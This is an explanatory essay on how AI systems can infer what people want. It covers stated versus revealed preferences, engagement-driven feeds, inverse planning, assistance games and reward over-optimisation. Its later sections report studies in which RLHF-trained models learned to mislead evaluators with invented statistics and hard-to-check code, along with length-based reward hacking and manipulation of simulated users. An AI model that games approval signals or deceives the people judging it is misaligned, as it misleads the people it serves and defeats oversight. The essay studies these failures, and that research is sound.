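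The experiment treats a person's next choice as the correct answer. If someone tells the AI to avoid reckless bets and then makes one, an AI that follows the instruction is marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that choices are better than statements at predicting later choices, but not that they reveal what people want. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) makes a related distinction between the answers people write and the answers they prefer. A model that learns from the answers people write will write as people do, which may not be what people want to read.

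### What people engage with on Twitter

Social media companies have relied on users' choices for years. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether users would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it, and showed them the tweets they were most likely to engage with. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether users wanted to see those tweets (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

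Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the other set. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and left users feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so a company that measured only time would have concluded that users liked its selection.

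*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses these data, notes that such algorithms are often defended as only reflecting what users prefer. Milli and colleagues could test that defence directly because they asked users about each tweet. It failed for political tweets but held up better for tweets in general, where engagement and stated preference weakly agreed.

The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked the roughly 20 tweets by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also showed fewer tweets from political opponents. Following users' stated preferences therefore made the feed more pleasant and possibly more one-sided. A version that broke ties in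 favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem, but it added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

These effects are small, and the study covers a single moment. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm may also have influenced whom they followed, in which case the recent tweets were not a neutral comparison.

### A user who can't stop scrolling

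Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can spend hours on something they don't want by comparing it to eating potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may be hoping that the host will take it away. A host who goes by how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl in either case.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. System 2 decides whether to visit the platform at all. Once there, the user looks at one item after another:

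- If an item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability *p*, the user goes on to the next item automatically.
- If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay or leave.
- After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough and gets nothing from any further items.

Each item is worth *v* to system 2 while it is interested, and costs *W* in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. System 1 then keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which cost time and give nothing back. For a user who visits, the averages are therefore

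$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to put down without making it any better.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
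| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The platform sees only the middle column. The figures in that column improve with every change until system 2 expects a visit to do more harm than good, and the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value of *p* that maximises viewing leaves the user with no benefit.

A longer session can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform instead offers content that never hooks system 1 but interests system 2 for longer, with *q* = 8/9, the user again views nine items on average, but the net benefit is 18, compared with 6 in the table. The platform can't distinguish the two cases by session length. In this model it wants only to help its users, so the mistake comes from treating viewing time as a measure of what they want.

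Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that everything habit-forming is bad. A change can make content both more enjoyable and harder to put down, and viewing and benefit may then rise together for a while before they diverge. A platform can look for where they diverge by collecting a small amount of other evidence, such as users' answers when asked whether they were glad they stayed.

The model also suggests which choices to trust. System 1 controls much of what a user does during a visit, but system 2 decides whether to visit. A decision to open the app, cancel a subscription or set a time limit is therefore better evidence of what the user wants than the next swipe.

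This advice depends on system 2 accurately estimating what a visit is worth. The founder returns to the flattering reviewer after thinking about it, because she expects the visits to help her company. In the model, her return would count as good evidence that the reviewer serves her. But her belief about the visits is mistaken, and self-control would not correct it.

### When to trust statements and when to trust choices

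Choices are the better guide when people face the same kind of decision repeatedly, bear the consequences and find it hard to explain what they do. The lottery experiment and purchases of ordinary goods both fit this description. The choices also have to resemble the decisions the AI will make, because knowing what someone pays for coffee is little help in predicting which mortgage they would want.

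When people choose quickly and out of habit, what they say may be more informative than what they choose, and developers can get better statements by asking specific questions. Statements are also more useful when a decision affects many people at once. A government setting rules for all self-driving cars would learn more from what people think the rule should be than from what each person would buy, because each buyer considers only their own situation. It would still need purchase figures to predict how many people would switch to self-driving cars.

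Sometimes a developer has both kinds of evidence and they disagree. Ellis and Huang tested how models handle this by giving them a participant's choices and instructions together. Where the two had led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The models differ in how much weight they give to people's words, and a user who doesn't know this may be surprised by what an AI does on their behalf.

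Collecting more judgements and choices won't help if a person is divided about what they want. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), a minority of economists consider preferences extremely hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes will buy them and say they regret it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what a person wants on reflection is what counts, but someone could reasonably object that the smoker's enjoyment counts too.

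Statements and choices can also agree and both be wrong. If the founder called the flattering reviewer the honest one and paid for that reviewer with her own money, the check would show no gap, because her statement and her payment would come from the same false belief about her cash.

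## Inferring motives from behaviour

To allow for the founder's false belief about her cash, an observer has to work out what she believes as well as watch what she does. Taylor proposed inverse planning for this and pointed to a cognitive science paper that explains the method.

### Planning in reverse

*Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) describes a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be behaving erratically, hurrying to her next errand after finishing one, or going somewhere else because she changed her mind. An observer chooses between these explanations by estimating how likely someone with each goal would be to move like that.

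The calculation needs a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the observer has seen anything, and a model of how people plan. Bayes' rule then combines them:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{behaviour} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The result is called the posterior. The planning model supplies *P*(behaviour | goal). Baker and colleagues assume that people usually take the best route to their goal but sometimes stray from it:

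$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta Q(\text{action},\,\text{goal})}$$

Here *Q* is how well an action serves the goal, including all its later effects, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. With two options, this is the same logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses.

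Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people at MIT, who watched animations of an "alien" moving around obstacles towards one of three lettered targets. Each animation stopped partway, and the subjects rated how likely each target was to be the alien's goal. Another 16 people saw the alien's whole path and judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. The researchers compared the ratings with the predictions of three models. The table gives each model's highest correlation with the ratings, over the settings they tried.

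| Model | Explanation for a detour | Judging as the path unfolds | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | The alien strayed from its route | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| A goal with a stop on the way | It had to pass through somewhere first | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| A goal that can change | It changed its mind | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Judgements made in hindsight separated the models. If an alien's goal is fixed and it finishes at target C, it must have been heading for C all along, so the end of the path should change an observer's view of the beginning. The subjects mostly didn't reason this way, and only the model with changing goals matched their judgements well.

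These correlations are evidence that people infer goals by something like inverse planning. They can't show that people infer them correctly, because an animated alien has no real goal to compare with the ratings. An AI that used the method to learn what people want would need a planning model that describes how people actually act, not just how observers think they act.

### The founder's first click

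An observer who knows nothing else about the founder considers two goals equally likely: she wants comfort, or she wants her business to survive. She opens the flattering reviewer first. Suppose that someone who wants comfort would do this with probability 0.88, and someone who wants the business to survive with probability 0.12. (The planning model gives these figures if β is 1 and the right reviewer is worth 2 units more than the wrong one.) The posterior for comfort is

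$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} = 0.88$$

The observer's confidence depends on β. After the same click, the observer would be 73% sure that she wants comfort if β were 0.5, and 98% sure if β were 2.

The observer has also assumed that people who want their business to survive stray from that aim only at random. But they may be tempted by praise. If a survival-seeker has an even chance of being tempted, and then opens the flattering reviewer with probability 0.9, the overall probability of the click is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.51. The posterior for comfort falls to

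$$\frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.51} \approx 0.63$$

Watching her for longer may not reveal her motive. Suppose she opens the flattering reviewer first on five days in a row. If temptation comes and goes at random each day, this raises the posterior probability that she wants comfort to 94%. If instead half of all survival-seekers are tempted every day and the other half never are, the probability reaches only 64%, because a steady weakness for praise looks almost the same as a wish for comfort. The observer can't tell from the clicks which kind of temptation to assume.

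Neither calculation accounts for the founder's actual problem: she mistakes the praise for an honest assessment. The planners in the 2007 models know the layout of the space they move through, so they never act on a false belief. Later versions infer beliefs and goals together. The table does this for the founder. It ignores temptation and assumes that half of survival-seekers can't tell which reviewer is honest. The last column shows the posterior if she then sees a forecast of her bank balance and switches to the critical reviewer.

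| Explanation | Before any click | After she opens the flattering reviewer | After she sees the forecast and switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants comfort | 50% | 64% | 19% |
| Wants survival, knows which reviewer is honest | 25% | 4% | 10% |
| Wants survival, thinks the flatterer is honest | 25% | 32% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the forecast corrects her mistake, so any survival-seeker now picks the critical reviewer with probability 0.88. If she went back to the praise, the posterior for comfort would rise to 93%. Her choice after seeing the forecast is much better evidence of her motive than another week of the same clicks, because the two main explanations now predict different behaviour. To get this evidence, an AI would have to show her the forecast, which she also needs.

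A real observer has to think of possible explanations as well as weigh them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to generate possible preferences and predict how a person with each would act. The test cases vary both which restaurants are open and which one the person walks towards, because walking past an open restaurant reveals more about their preferences than walking past a closed one. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and a belief. This makes the method practical outside simple grids. But the model of human error is then implicit in the language model, and nobody has written it down or checked it.

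### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a motive

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour can't determine both their goals and their habits of planning. An AI therefore can't learn the planning model along with the goals by looking for the pair that best explains what the person does.

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function *R* is what the person wants. The planner *p* turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work back to the pair. Many pairs fit, including these explanations of the founder:

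| What she wants | How she plans | Does it fit everything she does? |
|---|---|---|
| Her company's survival | Sensibly, apart from some mistakes | Yes |
| Her company's failure | She acts as if she wanted the exact opposite of what she wants | Yes |
| Nothing | She follows fixed habits, whatever she wants | Yes |
| To do, at each moment, whatever she in fact does | Perfectly | Yes |

The explanation in the second row turns both parts of the pair around. If −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then

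$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

so the behaviour is identical in every possible situation. Researchers already knew that several goals can explain the same behaviour, but if a person plans perfectly, observing them in more varied situations can remove most of that ambiguity. It doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer start with perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, and all four explanations still fit. A flawless predictor of the founder's behaviour would therefore leave her motive open.

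An AI that is wrong about a person's goal can serve that person badly. Whatever the AI does, at least one goal that fits the observations would make its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour) at least half the largest possible regret.

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair that explains the founder's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a plain record of what she would do. The "wants nothing" explanation is little more than that record. The explanation that she is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does adds only a few instructions. Both are close to the simplest explanations possible.

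The true explanation is probably longer. It has to specify, for example, exactly how far an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she will pay for wine by a different amount. Under the usual mathematical form of Occam's razor, each additional bit in a program halves its probability, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and support this with informal arguments. The result about opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture. Reversing both parts of a pair takes only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer "she wants it to survive" to "she wants it to fail".

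The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always invent one in which the true explanation is the shortest. They don't affect the posteriors calculated above, because those calculations already assumed a planning model, but they show that the assumption was unavoidable.

### Reading other people anyway

Many people at first think this can't be right, because everyone infers motives from behaviour all the time. When a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, witnesses will agree that he is angry. If he calms down, he will usually agree too.

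Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they include views about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. One such assumption is that people's regret is sincere. If the founder says in month nine, "I should have listened to the other reviewer", an observer who makes this assumption can rule out that she wanted the company to fail.

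The essay *Normative assumptions* develops the idea and shows how much these views matter. In anchoring experiments, people who have just heard a high number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one, even though the number has nothing to do with the product. Almost everyone calls this a bias. If a seller instead insults some buyers and compliments others, and the insulted buyers offer less, their lower offers look partly reasonable. If the whole exchange is also broadcast to the world, the lower offers look perfectly rational. In all three cases, something other than the product changes the price. People call the change a bias or a preference depending on whether they think the cause is something a person might sensibly care about.

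A reader of that essay added that even losing money repeatedly is irrational only if the person doesn't enjoy it. Similarly, two observers could agree on every fact about the founder's behaviour in her evenings with the flattering reviewer, but disagree about whether her pleasure in the praise is something she wants or a weakness that gets in the way of what she wants.

Armstrong answers the everyday objection by arguing that the shared assumptions work because people have similar minds and mostly meet in familiar situations. He expects the assumptions to fail outside those conditions. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he points out that the ability that lets people read each other also leads them to see motives in the weather and the stock market. If people were slower to see motives, they would make fewer of these mistakes but misread other people more often. He takes this trade-off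 as a sign that the ability comes from human evolution, not pure logic, and expects that aliens and humans would misread each other however much information they had.

He worries that a powerful AI system could change the world so much that people's ordinary sense of what someone wants no longer applies. Even in ordinary cases, people from different cultures can interpret behaviour differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1984 in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

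A commenter under *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* thought that even an alien could learn the everyday concept of a human motive from labelled examples, much as people learn the word "doorknob". Some cases would be unclear, as with most words.

Armstrong replied that a doorknob exists in the world, while a motive is an interpretation that someone places on an agent, and that two very different interpretations can be equally valid. The commenter then gave the example of a new factory worker who learns what it means for a machine to be "flooping" by hearing a colleague use the word in enough cases, without ever being given a definition. An AI could likewise build a model that predicts people, then learn from labelled examples which parts of the model people call wanting. The commenter claimed only that this would find the interpretation people ordinarily use, not the one correct interpretation,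 and the proposal seems workable for that purpose. Its weakness is that the labels are judgements, so an AI trained on them would learn what people say others want, which is the problem inverse planning was meant to avoid.

*Normative assumptions* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If a developer trains an AI on a database of labelled lies to correct for lies and biases, the labels still come from people with biases of their own. The essay suggests first teaching the AI to recognise the emotions and personal stories that people consider important, and only then letting it interpret what they say about their values, but notes that this still depends on human answers.

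Inverse planning is nevertheless better than copying verdicts. The founder's thumbs-up reflects her mistake about the cash, but she would probably agree that misinformed people don't want the results of their misinformation, and her mistake doesn't affect that general judgement. Developers still have to rely on what people say, but they can use statements that are less likely to be wrong.

### Assistance games

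Since any inference about motives may be wrong, an AI might do better to stay unsure and keep learning as it works. An assistance game models this mathematically. A person and an AI act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI starts with a range of possible goals and revises their probabilities as it sees what the person does. Researchers introduced these games in 2014 and 2016, originally under names that included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

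Uncertainty about a person's motives changes what the AI should do. Suppose an assistant assigns a 63% probability to the founder wanting comfort and 37% to her wanting her business to survive. Praise is worth 1 if she wants comfort and −10 if she wants survival, while a warning is worth −1 if she wants comfort and 10 if she wants survival. The assistant should warn her, even though she more likely wants comfort, because the expected value of a warning is 3.07 and that of praise is −3.07.

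| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Praise the plan | 0.63 × 1 − 0.37 × 10 = −3.07 |
| Warn her about the cash | −0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 10 = 3.07 |
| Ask what she wants, at a cost of 0.5, then act on the answer | 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.83 |

An assistant that acted only on her most likely goal would praise the plan. One that takes its uncertainty into account would prefer warning her to praising the plan, and would prefer asking her to either, as long as it expects a truthful answer. It also gains nothing by tricking her into approving, because its reward depends on her real goal, not her rating.

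Until recently, researchers had solved these games only for about ten or twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals in a version of the computer game Minecraft. A player has to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. They both gain a point for every correct block and lose a point for every incorrect one.

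A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, did badly at this. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually misplaces blocks at first, so the one trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the reward and the player's next actions, and had the assistant use those predictions to search through possible moves. They compared the assistants by pairing each with a simulated player that imitated human play, on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

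| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions needed, and players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the player broke one.

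The researchers could train the assistant this way because they had the plan of every house, which let the software score each block against the real goal. Nobody has such a plan for the founder's life, so Taylor's objection that human values have no answer key still applies. A developer who used the founder's ratings instead would bring back the incentive to win approval. The experiment does show that an AI can handle uncertainty over an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had considered impractical.

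An assistant can also fail by misjudging the purpose of a person's actions. Standard inverse planning treats people as if they were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can leave someone with no way to correct the assistant. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but can go at the side or on top for shape B. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

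A robot that assumes the person is working alone expects this move every time if the goal is A, and half the time if the goal is B. If it gave A a probability of *b* beforehand, its new probability is

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If *b* is 0.2, this comes to one third, so the robot still assigns B a higher probability and completes B. Putting the block on top would also have led to B. Whenever *b* is below one third, the person can't get shape A, however rational the robot assumes they are.

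The fix is to assume that people know the robot is watching. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top, because that removes any doubt. A block at the side therefore signals A, even though it would suit both shapes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning is enough to identify the goal and produce the best possible teamwork.

Earlier work criticised such robots for relying too much on the assumption that people are signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control. In a study of unfair offers, Treiman and colleagues found that people do adjust their behaviour when they know an AI is learning from it. But the founder opens the flattering reviewer at the end of a long day without meaning to signal anything. An assistant that read her click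 as a deliberate signal would learn the wrong goal faster.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated interactions in which what the user wants keeps changing, and provides efficient learning algorithms for both the assistant and the user, though a developer can't make the user follow theirs. All of these methods depend on an assumption about how people act on their goals, and interaction corrects the assistant's view of the goal only if that assumption is roughly right.

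### Are motives innate or learned?

How much of this effort is necessary depends partly on where motives come from. Taylor assumed that they depend heavily on human evolution, but several readers of *A case for AI alignment being difficult* disagreed. The commenter who had pointed out that children infer values argued that examples would be insufficient only if values were more built into the brain than seems plausible, since the same species has produced both Jains, whose religion teaches non-violence towards all living things, and Genghis Khan's Mongols. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky and others had greatly overestimated how much evolution fixes human values and underestimated the effect of experience.

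Taylor replied that children have some built-in sense of what to aim for, apart from what they learn to say. A reader offered the fear of heights as an innate motive, since people would have it even where heights were harmless. Taylor thought that some of it was learned, because toddlers are bad at avoiding falls down stairs. Taylor had also heard that children don't start out afraid of snakes but easily learn to fear them from other people, whereas they don't easily learn to fear flowers. The reader suggested that this happens because the brainstem detects slithering and scuttling and makes the child alert, and the child then readily learns to be afraid.

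If that is right, "innate or learned" is too simple a choice, because evolution can determine what people learn easily. But the evidence in the thread is weak. Taylor couldn't find a reference for the claim about snakes, and nobody cited twin studies, which could help separate inheritance from upbringing. Fears of snakes and heights are also very different from the wish to run a company.

The contrast between Jains and Mongols is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares behaviour rather than motives. A monk who sweeps insects from his path and a soldier who burns a city might both want the respect of their communities and have learned different ways to earn it. They might also want different things. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that deciding between these explanations requires assumptions about how each of them plans.

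Research on children mostly concerns how they explain other people's behaviour. Liu and Spelke (2017) report that by age five, children explain people's actions by assuming that people plan them to get the most benefit, but that the origins of this ability remain an open question. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that infants attribute goals to people at six months. These findings support the commenter's point that children can infer goals from examples, but they don't show whether children also get their own motives from examples.

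The size of the gap between judgement and motive depends on the answer. Suppose a culture teaches everyone to say that their concern for strangers is 80 out of 100, but inborn drives alone would set it at 20.

| Source of the motive | Real concern for strangers | Gap from what people say |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth learned, four-fifths innate | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 | 48 |
| Four-fifths learned, one-fifth innate | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 | 12 |

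If motives are mostly innate, a predictor trained on judgements could be far off in the same direction for almost everyone, and collecting more judgements wouldn't help. But people's motives would also be fairly alike, so findings about some people would apply to many others. If motives are mostly learned, judgements are a better guide to them, but motives differ more between cultures, and a predictor trained in one place would do worse in another.

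The table is based on the assumption that a culture teaches people to want what it teaches them to say. But children also learn from what adults do. A child whose parents praise honesty but reward flattery may learn to recommend honesty and practise flattery. The gap between what the child recommends and what the child does would then be wide, even though the child learned both.

Some gaps between people's judgements and what they want have nothing to do with this dispute. Whether the founder was born ambitious or learned ambition from her parents, she approves of the wrong reviewer because she is mistaken about when her money will run out.

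## Training an AI to win predicted approval

A predictor that has learned the founder's mistake about her cash starts to do harm when developers train an AI to get high scores from it. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the predictor overrates them.

Suppose a predictor scores 999 in every 1,000 answers correctly but rates the other one, which is worthless, above all the rest. In a test on random pairs of answers, it would misrank at most about 0.2% of the pairs. If a developer has the AI write *n* answers to each prompt and shows the user only the one with the highest score (best-of-*n* selection), the chance that the user sees a worthless answer is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

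| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Chance that the user sees a worthless one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without anyone generating a thousand answers, because it trains the AI to write high-scoring answers on the first attempt.

Over-optimisation occurs when developers push the score so high that real quality levels off or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

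With some scoring errors, picking the highest-scoring answers still improves quality, but more slowly than the scores rise. If the score is true quality plus random noise, and both vary equally, then on average half of an answer's advantage in score is real. An answer that scores four points above average is about two points better than average.

Other errors grow as the AI's answers become less like the ones raters compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the predictor may reward length without limit, and the AI will write longer answers than any rater saw. The extra length eventually stops improving the answers, but the score keeps rising. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

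### The curve for best-of-n selection

Measuring over-optimisation requires reliable quality scores for many answers, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller predictors on 90,000 of the pairs, optimised against those predictors, and scored the results with the gold model.

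They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the AI answers as it did originally and grows as its answers become less like the original ones. For best-of-*n* selection it depends only on *n*. With *d* as its square root, the true quality of the chosen answers followed a simple curve:

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad \text{true quality} = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

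α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the predictor's errors reduce that gain. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with zero set at the original AI's average answer. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
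| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, or about *n* = 43. Choosing from 1,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four, and takes far more computation. The developer can't see this from the predictor's scores, because the score of the chosen answer keeps rising with *n*.

Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000 answers. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*).

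Larger predictors had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The researchers also tried the KL penalty, a common safeguard that deducts points as the AI's answers drift from its original ones. It worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality for a given amount of drift, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

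### Later measurements

The curve dates from 2022 and describes models of the GPT-3 generation. Later work has extended it to other training methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs when a model is trained directly on pairs of answers, even though this method uses no separate predictor. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, the results fitted the same curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

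Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

$$\text{gain in true quality} \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is how much answers vary in quality, *K* is the limit on KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets limits the improvement, so a developer who raises *K* beyond ln(*pM*) can't expect any further gain and risks over-optimisation.

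To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and trained predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best quality they could reach grew in line with the square root of ln *M*, which rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise, and noise that flipped a third of the labels weakened the fit only slightly. For the smallest predictor, plain ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns.

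Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new predictor to the AI's latest answers. Gao and colleagues derived from their curve, but did not test, that splitting the training into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the final quality if α and β stay the same each time. With the invented values above and *d* = 10, quality would be about 3.1 after one long round and 7.3 after four short ones.

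All these experiments treat a model's verdicts as the truth, so they measure only how far the predictor departs from that model's labels. Gao and colleagues point out a second source of over-optimisation that their set-up leaves out, the difference between the labels and what people intend. Taylor's objection concerns this difference, which more comparisons and fresh predictors don't remove. If a developer collected another 300,000 thumbs-ups from founders who enjoy praise, the predictor would only estimate more accurately how much they enjoy it.

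### Wrong answers that convince people

The second gap can be measured on tasks where answers are right or wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, an AI picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with ordinary RLHF and had people judge the models' work before and after this training.

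For the reading task, 35 evaluators used to reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different predictor of human approval. One predictor had learned from evaluations of the same task by people with no time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI answers. The researchers had too little data to train a predictor for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with human verdicts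 almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

| Training target | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predictor for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena predictor | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

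The answers were barely more correct after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to see what training had changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The earlier model also sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After training, it produced plausible statistics and argued consistently for one option. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

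The training target seems to explain the result. When the researchers rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Three minutes is very little time to judge a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when checking is hard. People with more time or better tools might take longer to mislead. But the founder is also short of time, and she can't look up whether a forecast of next year's revenue is right.

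### Simulated users who are easy to win over

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI learns from its users' thumbs-ups instead of paid evaluators' judgements. Language models played the users because experimenting on real people would have raised ethical problems.

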